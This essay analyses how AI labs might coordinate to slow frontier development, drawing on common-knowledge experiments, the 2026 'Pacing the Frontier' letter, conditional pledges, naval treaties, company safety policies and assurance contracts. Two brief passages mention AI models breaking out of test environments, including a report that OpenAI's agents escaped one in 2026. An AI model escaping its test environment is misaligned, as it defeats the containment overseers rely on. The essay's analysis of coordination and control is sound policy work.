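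This second tendency can lead to large losses. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, asked 802 people to imagine two colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart. They may meet for coffee if both arrive before 9:00, and otherwise both must go straight to their offices. Someone who arrives at 8:50 should skip coffee, because the colleague may be coming at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 should then skip it too, because the colleague may be coming at 8:50, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier arrival time. Participants went for coffee anyway, though the penalty for ending up in different places was up to 921 times the deduction for meeting successfully. Two labs with a private understanding could make the same mistake, and one would slow down while the other raced.

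*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known comparison of the different levels of knowledge. Participants played in pairs, one as a butcher and the other as a baker. They could make hot dogs and buns together or work alone for a smaller but certain profit. The pairs differed in what each player knew about the chance to earn more together. The researchers created common knowledge by announcing that chance over a loudspeaker. Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) gives the approximate results. Another team repeated the experiment in 2019 with 247 people.

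| What the player knows | Chose to work together, 2014 | Chose to work together, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Working together would pay more | 15% | 39% |
| The partner knows this too | 50% | 43% |
| The partner also knows that the player knows | 50% | 55% |
| All of this is common knowledge | 85% | 70% |

Half of the players took the risk with only a layer or two of shared knowledge, so full common knowledge isn't necessary. It still made players more likely to take the risk, though the effect was smaller in the repeat. If a lab expected its rival to behave like these players, it would put the chance of the rival slowing above 2/3 only under the conditions in the bottom row, and by just three percentage points in the 2019 results. Real labs also have far more to lose than the butcher in the game, who risked only unsold sausages.

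### Misjudging what others want

People often misjudge how many others agree with them. When most members of a group hold a view but wrongly think most of the others don't, psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance.

The largest study of how people misjudge each other's willingness to act is on climate change. Peter Andre and three colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries and discussed the results in Evans (2024), *Why global support for climate action is 'systematically underestimated'*. They asked people whether they would give 1 percent of their income to fight global warming, and 69 percent said yes. On average, people guessed that 43 percent of their fellow citizens would, according to Our World in Data. A majority was willing in 114 countries, but in 110 countries most people thought the willing were a minority. Andre and his colleagues consider this underestimate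 harmful because many people are "conditional cooperators", who contribute more when they believe others will.

Telling people how many others support climate action has had disappointing results so far, though it should help if pessimism about that support is the obstacle. *What we think others think and do about climate change* (2025) reports that people in 11 countries underestimated support for climate action by between 7.5 and 20.8 percentage points. Giving them the true figures changed very little except their willingness to voice their own opinion, which rose so slightly that it might have been chance.

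Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*, describes surveys of more than 5,000 Germans and Americans that measured donations as well as intentions. In the first, 37 percent said they would give 1 percent of their household income to the conservation charity WWF. When the researchers gave them the chance, 4 percent did. Participants slightly underestimated how many would say yes, guessing 34 percent, but greatly overestimated how many would give, guessing 23 percent. In later surveys, learning that 68 percent were willing to give made people more willing themselves but had no obvious effect on what they gave.

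These results should worry anyone who relies on declarations of willingness, because only about one in nine people who said yes went on to give. Kevin Tiede, who led the research, warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because people might have given more with more time and a choice of charity. But a lab that thought its rivals' promises were anywhere near this unreliable would never reach a threshold of 2/3.

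Correcting beliefs worked much better in Saudi Arabia. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) found that the vast majority of young married men privately supported women working outside the home, but thought that far fewer men like them did. Men who were told the true level of support became more willing to help their wives look for work, and months later their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home.

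I suspect the results differ because different things were holding people back. If a husband mainly fears what other men will think, learning that they approve removes the obstacle. A donor still has to part with the money, however many others give. An AI company employee who is afraid to speak up is like the husband, but the company itself is more like the donor, because it would lose customers by slowing down. Revealing how many people are worried may therefore do more to get employees to speak up than to get companies to slow down.

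The climate experiments also did not create common knowledge, because participants learned what others thought but could not tell whether those others had learned it too. A Stanford researcher whom Milligan interviewed suggested that people may need to experience a norm directly, and that visible acts such as protests may influence others more than private donations do.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

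AI company employees had already used an open letter to show one another where they stood. Early in 2026, staff of Google and OpenAI signed one urging limits on the military use of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes them as accusing the US Department of War of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that a rival would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

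*Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing the whole field. The signers wrote that the world lacks these tools. Society may need "the option to buy time", they argued, because the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

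Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, accurately described the employees' open letter as a request for tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that many opponents ignored this distinction.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said one reason he signed was that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", which is similar to Chwe's argument. He also wanted the labs to start designing these mechanisms without waiting for the government.

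The letter suited this purpose well because anyone could read the list of signers, and every signer knew that colleagues, rivals and officials could read it too. The list included Amodei, two of OpenAI's most senior researchers and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing, according to Mowshowitz. He wrote that the letter gave him more hope, partly because he learned that so many people would sign. He follows the industry closely, so if he was surprised, executives at rival labs may have been too.

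But Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language, Axios reported. That makes the letter weaker evidence of what employees would have said independently and better evidence of what the company's leaders were willing to have them say in public. The leaders' position matters more to a rival trying to predict what OpenAI will do.

### How many signed, and how many did not

A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from the day of publication has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. By August 2 the total was 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

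Mowshowitz quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask of the share of staff who had signed by the first evening. Trask counted the names on the website and took the number of employees from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signers | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

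A public list of signatories also reveals who did not sign, so low support becomes common knowledge too. Before the letter, a sceptical executive might have feared that half the staff would sign it. Afterwards, the executive could point out that about 96 percent had not.

The share of employees who signed is weak evidence of how many agreed. It would be 4 percent whether 4 percent agreed and all of them signed, or 80 percent agreed and one in twenty of them signed. Many employees may not have seen the letter on its first day, or may have worried about their jobs. Nearly a quarter of the early signers withheld their names, which suggests that some people who agreed saw a risk in signing. Mowshowitz adds that the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff, who signed at a much higher rate.

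A letter with many signatures leaves far less room for such doubts. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, about 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter demanding his return, according to a forum comment titled *Just to clarify*. They threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. Because about 90 percent of the staff had signed, the board could hardly doubt that most of them would leave. The 2026 signers made no threat, and they were mainly addressing a government that didn't employ any of them.

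### One word for several wishes

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the race to superintelligence stopped, criticised the letter clause by clause in comments that Mowshowitz reproduces. He was glad the letter existed and praised its openness about automated research, but he thought much of its wording hid how serious the danger was. He suspected the public would read "emerging risks" as today's problems, such as models that break out of test environments, while many signers meant that AI might wipe out humanity. He also called "pace" a weasel word. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

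Mowshowitz agreed that the letter was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and defended the choice. He thought it would have lost many signatures if it had used the word "stop". People could sign a request to prepare for a slowdown without agreeing on how bad the risks were or whether it was time to act.

The signers' comments show how much disagreement the wording covered, even within OpenAI. Leo Gao wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Micah Carroll thought an indefinite ban on AI development might soon be desirable. Dean Ball didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan. A fourth OpenAI signer opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause.

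Vague wording limits what a letter can make common knowledge. Chwe stresses that people need to know both that others have received a message and how they will understand it. In his example, a 1976 plan for an Islamic court of appeal in Nigeria risked setting off a religious conflict. Yoruba Christians did not feel threatened, because they knew that Yoruba Muslims would not take the plan as a call to arms. Readers of *Pacing the Frontier* had no such shared understanding of the word "pace". If one lab's staff take it to mean halving the speed of research this year, and another's take it to mean an emergency plan for the 2030s, they can count on each other only for what the two readings have in common.

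They agree that the tools should exist, which is what the signers requested. The ambiguity therefore did little harm to the letter's own aim, and it probably attracted signers with influence in Washington. But the letter could not make one lab much more confident that another would slow down, because the signers never said when they would want a slowdown or how large it should be. Soares's criticism is strongest against anyone who cites the letter as proof that the industry has agreed to slow down.

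### When everyone knows and the race goes on

Kyle Thomas, who led the butcher and baker experiments, told the Harvard Gazette that coordination poses "a knowledge problem rather than a motivation problem". In a prisoner's dilemma, however, the problem is motivation. Two labs in that position can truthfully declare in public that they would both prefer a joint slowdown to a race. But each would still gain by racing, and that is also common knowledge, so neither has reason to expect the other to hold back.

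Even in a stag hunt, a public call can make it common knowledge that a lab *said* it was willing to slow down without making it common knowledge that the lab is willing. A lab that secretly planned to keep racing would gladly join the call, for the reason Aumann gave. Publicity spreads a credible promise more effectively than private messages do, but it makes the promise more credible only if the lab would suffer consequences for breaking it in front of so many witnesses.

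Publicity can also strengthen the expectation that rivals will keep racing. *Pacing the Frontier* openly acknowledged the competitive pressure against slowing down alone, which helps to explain why its signers turned to the government. But because the statement was public, every lab learned, and knew the others had learned, that insiders across the industry saw strong reasons not to go first. In the stag hunt, a lab that lowered its estimate of the chance of its rival slowing from 70 percent to 60 would switch from slowing to racing. The practical harm was probably small, because the labs were already racing.

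The letter also lacked signatures from some of the most important rivals. Most of the signatures came from American-owned companies. Whether those companies slow down may depend on what they expect Chinese developers to do, and a list of names from San Francisco and London gives them almost no information about that.

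## Conditional pledges: I will if you will

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* never said what would make them want a slowdown, or what their companies would do if one began. Someone who makes a conditional pledge says both, promising to act if named others do something specific. Kennedy made one in 1963, when he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not.

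A complete pledge has six parts. Suppose lab A makes one to labs B and C:

- *Who must move:* labs B and C.
- *The trigger*, meaning the observable event that brings the pledge into force: both have halted every training run above a stated size.
- *The promised act:* A halts its own runs above that size for six months.
- *The check:* an auditor with access to all three companies' data centres confirms each halt.
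- *The deadline:* B and C have until March 1, and A must follow within a week.
- *The penalty:* A has deposited $1 billion with a third party, and loses it if it keeps training.

Each missing part gives A an excuse. Without an auditor, A can claim that B is still training in secret. Without a deadline, A can agree to halt but keep postponing the start.

A lab that calls for everyone to slow down has promised nothing, so it can keep racing even if all its rivals stop. A threat does commit the speaker, but to hurting listeners who don't comply. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling noted that a speaker has to carry out a promise when it succeeds and a threat when it fails. If lab A pledges to halt once labs B and C do, it must still halt after it has what it wanted from them, so before they move, B and C have good reason to ask what penalty A would face for breaking its pledge.

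The condition that triggers a pledge determines how much damage one holdout can do. Hovi's *Leading by Example Versus Leading by Conditional Commitment* describes an experiment in which a leader commits in advance to one contribution if three followers give enough and another if they don't. In one version, the followers must give an average of at least half of what they have. In another, every follower must give at least half. The average lets one follower give nothing if the others make up for it. The stricter trigger prevents that, but it also lets any one follower release the leader from the promise by giving less.

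### What a pledge changes for two labs

Suppose lab A promises to slow if and only if lab B does, and a machine that A can't override carries out the promise immediately. B then gets 4 if it slows, because both labs slow, and 2 if it races, because both race. So B does best to slow. Neither lab can end up slowing alone, so A can't get 0. The pledge works even with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, because B can no longer get 5 by racing while A slows.

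No such machine exists for AI labs. With an ordinary pledge, B has to slow first and trust A to follow. In the stag hunt, A wants to follow because it gets 4 by slowing and only 3 by racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, A gets 5 by breaking its word and 4 by keeping it, so B needs to know that A would face a penalty of more than 1 for breaking it.

If B can't tell which game A is in, it faces the same choice as any lab that goes first, and should slow only if it thinks A is more likely than not to follow. The pledge has moved the risk of slowing alone from A to B. The labs could reduce this risk by slowing in monthly steps, so that neither is ever more than one step ahead of the other.

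Two pledges can also leave each side waiting for the other. Suppose A promises to slow once B has slowed, and B promises to slow once A has. Both can race forever without breaking their word. They would also keep their word if they both slowed, but neither promise requires anyone to slow first.

One of them could end the wait by going first. Irving, who doubts that companies will act on conditional promises when the evidence is ambiguous, proposes a trial pause of this kind. They could also agree on a date and start together, or hand their pledges to a third party, who would put into effect the greatest restraint that all the pledges allow.

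### A rule that ends the waiting

Reischmann (2015) tested the last of these solutions in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*. The 195 participants in Heidelberg, mostly students, played in groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, every player could keep 10 points or put them into a common project, and each contribution gave everyone in the group 6 points. Contributing therefore left a player 4 points worse off whatever the others did, but each player got 30 points if all five contributed and only 10 if nobody did.

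Players in some groups chose whether to contribute. In the others, each player said how many of the other four had to contribute before they would. A computer then found the largest set of contributors that satisfied everyone's conditions. If all five players required four others, their conditions would be met whether everyone contributed or no one did, and the computer would make all five contribute. Requiring four others was also safe, because a player who did so would contribute only if everyone else did.

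Both kinds of group contributed at similar rates at first, but in the second half of the game, people who could set conditions contributed 93 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those who couldn't. In a harder version, each player had a one-in-five chance of getting nothing from the project, and nobody knew which of the others were in that position. Among players who did benefit, the rates were 81 percent with conditions and 53 percent without.

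*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) proves that play under this rule settles only on outcomes where nobody could gain without someone else losing. The proof assumes that players keep adjusting their conditions to do at least as well as before, and never accept one that could make them contribute and end up worse off. Free-riding is still possible under the rule. If one of the five refuses to contribute and the other four each agree to contribute if at least three others do, the four get 24 points each and the refuser gets 34. All five are still better off than if nobody had contributed.

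Conditional promises can also collapse together. In the harder version of the game, cooperation broke down near the end, even more sharply than in the groups without conditions. Some players tried to free-ride, and each withdrawal released the others from their promises. A pact among AI labs could collapse the same way if one lab resumed training.

In the experiment, the computer carried out every pledge, so nobody could break one. To get the same guarantee, labs would need a body with the authority to enforce their pledges, or a contract that a court would enforce. The results therefore show that people will make useful conditional offers when they can rely on enforcement, but they do not show whether such offers work without it.

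### One commitment for everybody

Conditions are hard to compare when each party writes its own. In 2015, the engineer David MacKay and three economists argued that countries should agree on a single commitment that applies to all of them. Their article, reprinted in *Global Carbon Pricing* (Cramton, MacKay and colleagues, 2017), explains the idea with a ten-player game.

Each of ten players has $10 and pledges some of it to a common pot. A referee enforces the pledges, doubles the pot and shares it equally, so each dollar paid in returns 20 cents to every player. In the first version of the game, everyone pays exactly what they pledged, so a selfish player pledges nothing. In the second version, everyone pays only as much as the lowest pledge. A player who pledges $10 then can't lose money, and if all ten do so, each ends up with $20.

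The outcome of this thought experiment depends heavily on the players being identical. If one of them pledged only $2, all ten would pay $2 each and finish with $12. A player who gained only 5 cents from each dollar in the pot would lose 50 cents for every dollar each player paid, so that player would pledge nothing, and then nobody would pay anything.

For real countries, MacKay and his co-authors proposed a common minimum price on carbon emissions, which willing countries would set by a supermajority vote. Rich countries would also pay poor ones. They thought a price would be easier to agree on than a set of emissions limits. Before the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, negotiators suggested at least ten formulas for deciding how much each country should cut, but could not agree on any. Countries instead chose their own targets, which ranged from an 8 percent cut to a 10 percent increase.

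AI labs would need their own equivalent of the carbon price. For instance, a limit on the computing power used to train a model is easy to state, but it would hurt a lab that relies on very large training runs more than one that relies on better algorithms.

### Can one large player move the others?

The conditional offer most often discussed in climate policy comes from a single large player. Underdal and colleagues (2012), in *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?*, asked whether an actor such as the European Union could use such an offer to get the United States, China, India or Japan to do more. They estimated that when any of these players cuts its emissions, the others can cut theirs more cheaply, which leaves more room for agreement. But the savings seemed too small to change anyone's policy significantly without a deal. They also found that domestic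 politics tends to give extra weight to powerful groups that would lose from stricter policy.

In *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments*, Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018) tested this kind of leadership in a laboratory game where one leader and three followers could contribute to a common good. The leader could make a promise that depended on what the followers did, and the researchers varied how credible the promise was and how much fulfilling it would affect the followers. A promise could raise contributions if it was credible or if fulfilling it would make a substantial difference to the followers. Neither feature had a significant effect if the leader stood to take a disproportionate share of the gains.

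That last result is awkward for a leading AI lab. Its rivals may see a freeze as a way to protect its lead, so its offer may do little, even if the same offer would be persuasive from a mid-ranked lab.

Countries differ on whether to attach conditions to their climate targets. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) argues that countries free-ride under the Paris Agreement because most national targets are unconditional, and proposes binding commitments that depend on one another. But *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) counts more than 120 countries whose targets include some explicit condition. Many poorer countries ask for money or technology, which is different from offering to match another country's cuts.

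Aklin and his colleagues also asked more than 10,000 people in large emitting countries how they would respond to such pledges. Hearing about another country's conditional pledge did not make people want larger cuts at home, but hearing about an unconditional one did slightly, if it was more ambitious than what they already wanted. People were also less willing to send money to poorer countries whose pledges were mostly conditional, perhaps because the conditions made those countries seem less serious.

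Most people wanted their own country's pledge to be unconditional up to the level that the survey described as necessary to prevent dangerous warming, and accepted conditions only beyond that. These surveys measured public opinion, and a government or a rival company may judge a conditional offer quite differently. But they suggest that a lab hoping to impress the public should first do something unconditionally, and attach conditions only to anything further.

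### Churchill's naval holiday

In March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister responsible for the British navy, told Parliament how British shipbuilding would respond to Germany's. Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13* records his figures for capital ships, the largest warships of the time. German law provided for 12 new ones over six years, and Britain planned to build 21. If Germany added two, Britain would add four, and if Germany added three, Britain would add six.

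Churchill made a pledge along with this threat. He expected Germany to start three capital ships in 1913 and Britain to start five in response. If Germany took a "holiday" and built none that year, he said, Britain would build none either, and Germany would save between £6 million and £7 million. Britain could easily see whether Germany had met the condition, because a battleship under construction is hard to hide. Britain also risked little, since it normally waited for Germany to start its ships before starting its own. The promise would lapse if an unforeseen danger arose elsewhere.

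He wanted this to happen without negotiation. Each country would remain free to build what it liked, and Britain would respond to what Germany did. Kaiser Wilhelm II sent word that such arrangements were possible only between allies.

Churchill repeated the idea in March 1913 and extended it to every naval power. In Hansard's *Mr. Churchill's Statement*, he explains that Britain would not press Berlin directly because the Reichstag, the German parliament, had already approved that year's three ships, and a formal request would bring only a refusal and recriminations. This avoided a public rebuff, but it also meant that nobody worked out the terms. When the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, discussed the offer in April, a newspaper cable from Berlin titled *Britain and Germany* carried the headline "Concrete proposals wanted". In August a member of Parliament asked Churchill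 to define the plan in a way that would meet other countries' difficulties, and he replied that he had nothing to add (Hansard, 1913).

In October he finally made the offer specific. If Germany delayed its two ships for 1914 by twelve months, Britain would delay its four for as long. *The "Naval Holiday"*, a report from London that month, describes a cool reception from the British press and German correspondents. Germany never accepted the offer.

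So vagueness can't have been the main obstacle. A holiday would have saved both countries money but left Britain as far ahead as before, and Germany's leaders did not accept that they had lost the race. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, the two countries' arms control talks never had a chance, because neither would accept an agreement to its own disadvantage. Germany had also wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, and Churchill's plan did not include that promise. The historian John Maurer (2014) thinks working with Churchill would have served Germany's interests better, but says the German government regarded the proposal as nonsense.

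### Hughes names the ships

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a naval conference in Washington on November 12, 1921, with a speech that surprised almost everyone there. He proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building capital ships for ten years and scrap 66 that they already had or were building. He named ships that each navy should give up. The American share was 30, of which 15 were still under construction.

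In February 1922 the three countries, along with France and Italy, signed a treaty that limited the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese capital ships in the ratio 5:5:3. Hughes had wanted Japan to scrap the *Mutsu*, a new battleship, but Japan kept it. In return, the United States completed two ships that he had listed for scrapping, and Britain built two new ones. Japan accepted the smaller fleet partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific. American codebreakers also helped, because they were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew the smallest fleet its delegates were allowed to accept.

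The treaty bound all the parties at once, so nobody had to go first. It had no inspectors, but battleships were still hard to hide in 1922. Navies competed instead by building cruisers, smaller warships that the treaty limited in size but not in number. Japan later gave two years' notice that it was leaving, and the limits on battleships lasted until the end of 1936.

Hughes probably doesn't deserve credit for all 66 ships, since some might never have gone to sea even without a treaty. Britain was heavily in debt from the First World War, Japan's navy was consuming a large part of the national budget, and the US Congress was reluctant to pay for the American programme. But without a treaty, each government would have found it harder to cut back while unsure what the other two would do.

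### Europe's offer of 30 percent

In 2007 the European Union's leaders promised to cut the bloc's greenhouse gas emissions to 20 percent below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did, and offered to make the cut 30 percent if others joined in. Insurance Journal's *European Union Maintains Current Carbon Emissions Offer* (2010) quotes the condition from a draft letter to the United Nations. Other developed countries had to commit to "comparable" reductions, and developing countries had to "contribute adequately". The letter repeated the offer a month after the Copenhagen climate conference failed to produce a binding treaty. The EU never put the higher target into effect.

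The wording was open to dispute, and the EU itself would judge whether others had done enough. But a clearer condition would have made little difference to the result. The United States offered a cut of 17 percent from its 2005 level, which was only about 4 percent below its 1990 level and far from comparable by any interpretation.

Several other governments also made their offers conditional. Japan offered a 25 percent cut if all the major economies joined a fair and effective agreement. Australia and Norway each had a basic target and a higher one that depended on what others did. These governments faced the two labs' problem on a larger scale, since each could truthfully say it would do more if the rest did.

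The extra European cuts also offered little incentive to a country such as China or the United States. They amounted to 10 percent of the EU's 1990 emissions, or roughly 1 percent of world emissions in 2010. Europe's own emissions fell sharply in the recession after 2008, which made the 20 percent target much cheaper to meet. In 2010 the British, French and German environment ministers argued for moving to 30 percent without waiting for other countries. By 2019 the EU's emissions were about a quarter below their 1990 level. The condition may therefore have delayed cuts that Europe could have made anyway.

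A conditional pledge can cause a dispute even when its condition seems to have been met. In 2008 Norway's politicians promised to make the country carbon neutral by 2050, or by 2030 if there was a new international climate agreement. The Paris Agreement of 2015 seemed to meet that condition, but Energi og Klima's *Climate neutrality the Norwegian way* explains that Norway had expected the new agreement to include a system for buying emissions cuts from other countries, and Paris provided no clear one. The government tried to persuade parliament not to bring the date forward, but parliament did so in 2016.

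| | Naval holiday, 1912–13 | Washington, 1921 | EU's 30 percent offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must move | Germany first, then Britain | The United States, Britain and Japan together | Other countries first, then the EU |
| Trigger | Germany starts no capital ships for a year | All three agree to the plan | Others make "comparable" or "adequate" efforts |
| Promised act | Britain cancels or delays its matching ships | The United States scraps 30 ships | The EU cuts emissions by 30 percent instead of 20 |
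| Check | Ships visible in the yards | Ships visible in the yards | The EU's own judgement of others' efforts |
| Deadline | The next building year | Dates in the treaty | A target for 2020, but no date for the decision |
| Penalty | None beyond a return to building | None beyond a return to building | None |
| Result | Germany refused | Treaty in three months | Never triggered |

The penalties were equally weak in all three cases, so they can't explain why only Washington succeeded. Churchill's offer had a clear trigger and a reliable check, so those were not sufficient for success. The most important difference seems to be what the other side stood to gain. Hughes offered to give up ships that would have made the American fleet the strongest in the world, and neither Britain nor Japan could afford to outbuild it. Churchill's offer would have preserved a British lead that Germany still hoped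 to narrow. This fits the experiment by Helland and colleagues, in which followers ignored a leader who would take too much of the benefit.

Hughes also proposed that everyone start together, so no government had to wait for another to go first. His plan needed the consent of only three governments, whereas the European offer depended on dozens. Three cases are too few to show how much each of these advantages mattered.

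### What AI companies have promised

OpenAI's 2018 charter contained one of the industry's first conditional pledges. The company worried that the last stage before artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work) would become a race with no time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

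The charter was unusual because it required no restraint in return. OpenAI would give up its own attempt to win if a trustworthy rival was ahead. But the charter left the details to case-by-case agreements and named no outside judge, deadline or penalty. OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough and close enough to success, so it could keep competing indefinitely without clearly breaking its promise.

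Later company policies contain the opposite condition, which allows a company to do less if its competitors do less. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2024 set out the safeguards the company would require as its models became more capable. It allowed Anthropic to lower those requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. In that case, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. OpenAI added a similar clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, but said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's adoption of its own protocols depended partly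 on whether others adopted similar ones.

A company with such a clause is less likely to be the only one that holds back. The clause could also discourage rivals from cutting corners, much as each lab in the repeated game slows only as long as the other does. This works only if rivals care whether the company relaxes its safeguards. A rival that fears a disaster might care, but one that thinks mainly about sales might be pleased to have set a lower standard for everyone. The trigger is also easy to misjudge, because companies can't see most of one another's safeguards. If each overestimates how careless the others are, they could all weaken their protections even though none meant to go first.

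In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise, made in 2023, to pause training if its models became too dangerous for the safeguards it had in place. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when competitors were racing ahead.

The 2026 policy separates the steps Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it asks of everyone. The second set consists of stricter safeguards that the company thinks the whole industry would need to keep the risks acceptable. Separating them gives a more honest account of the limits of what one company will do, and lets outsiders see how large the gap is between the two sets.

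A recommendation to the industry is still only a call unless Anthropic says what would make it adopt the stricter measures itself. The policy does this in part. Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The first promise is a conditional pledge, but if every lab only matched the others, their standards might never rise. The second applies when a delay would be least likely to put Anthropic behind. However, the company judges both conditions itself, and when the leading firms are a few months apart, it can easily conclude that it isn't leading.

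Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has come closer to a plain "I will if you will". At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every other company and country would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Taken at face value, the answer suggests he sees the race as a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

It is weak evidence, though, because a lab that planned to exploit everyone else's pause would gladly give the same answer. Hassabis also said only what he would advocate and did not promise that his company would stop. And the condition is almost impossible to meet, since a single company or country could prevent it. A usable pledge would have to name the few rivals whose restraint matters most to the lab making it, or be a joint pledge that takes effect once enough labs have signed.

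### Pausing when a test finds danger

An earlier proposal has a trigger that doesn't depend on who slows first. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, suggested that AI developers pause whenever one of them finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model, such as the ability to help someone create a biological weapon. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
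2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, along with any similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. Researchers find out why the model failed, and the developer adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

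The labs could do this voluntarily under public pressure, by signing an agreement, by hiring a common auditor or because a law required it. An auditor who tested every lab's models could tell all the labs when a model failed, which might also reduce the risk of breaking antitrust law. By default, the scheme would depend on the labs' goodwill, but Alaga and Schuett suggest that whistleblower protection, outside investigators or binding contracts could strengthen it.

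With a common trigger, labs don't have to wait for each other to stop first, because a failed test requires them all to stop at the same time. A lab also has less to lose by being honest about a danger, because it no longer has to stop alone while its rivals continue.

But a lab that doesn't want to stop has a reason to test its models leniently or not at all, and Alaga and Schuett expect that some developers would skip the tests because testing takes time. The proposal also leaves open how dangerous a model must be to fail the tests, and how similar another model must be before its developer has to pause. A lab that is behind has the most to gain from these gaps, because it could argue that its models are too weak to count as similar, keep training and use the pause to catch up.

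When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in the summer of 2026, the company paused training on its own. Under coordinated pausing, an auditor might have treated the escape as a failed test, and the next step would have been to decide which models at Anthropic and Google were similar enough to pause too.

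## Assurance contracts: binding only if enough sign

If two labs each promise to slow once the other has slowed, both can wait forever. An assurance contract avoids this by binding its signatories only once a set number or share of parties has signed. It then binds them all at the same time, so no lab has to slow first.

An assurance contract binds its signatories once enough of them have signed. A petition may also have a target number of signatures, but reaching it obliges nobody to do anything. A two-party conditional pledge binds one side only after the other has acted, and people can argue about whether it has. A count of signatures is much harder to dispute, so arguments about conduct under an assurance contract can start only later, when the signatories have to show they are keeping their word.

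The economist Alexander Tabarrok (2017), in *Making Markets Work Better*, quotes the philosopher David Hume on why such agreements get harder as groups grow. Hume thought two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each sees that the whole project fails if he doesn't do his part. Among a thousand people, each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the others.

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) uses the example of a town that needs a dike six feet high to hold back a river. A lower dike is useless. A resident who helps to build gets 900 if the others help too, and loses 100 if they don't. A resident who stays at home gets 950 if the others build and nothing if they don't. Staying at home is therefore always better for the resident, whose work would be wasted if the others didn't build and isn't needed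 if they do.

A mayor can remove residents' fear of wasted effort by promising that work on a dike will start only if enough people turn up. Residents are still tempted to let others do the work. The mayor can remove that temptation too by announcing that the town will build the dike only if every resident agrees to help.

### Five labs and a threshold

Suppose five labs each decide whether to slow. Each lab that slows loses 5 but makes a disaster less likely, which is worth 2 to every lab, including itself. A lab that slows alone gets 2 − 5 = −3. If all five slow, each gets 10 − 5 = 5. But a lab gains 3 by racing, whatever the others do, because it avoids losing 5 and gives up only 2.

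| Labs that slow | Each lab that slows gets | Each lab that races gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | – |

If the contract needs all five signatures, a lab that refuses gets 0, because the contract fails and everyone races. A lab that signs gets 5 if the other four sign too. Every lab is then *pivotal*, meaning that its signature determines whether the contract takes effect, so no lab can free-ride.

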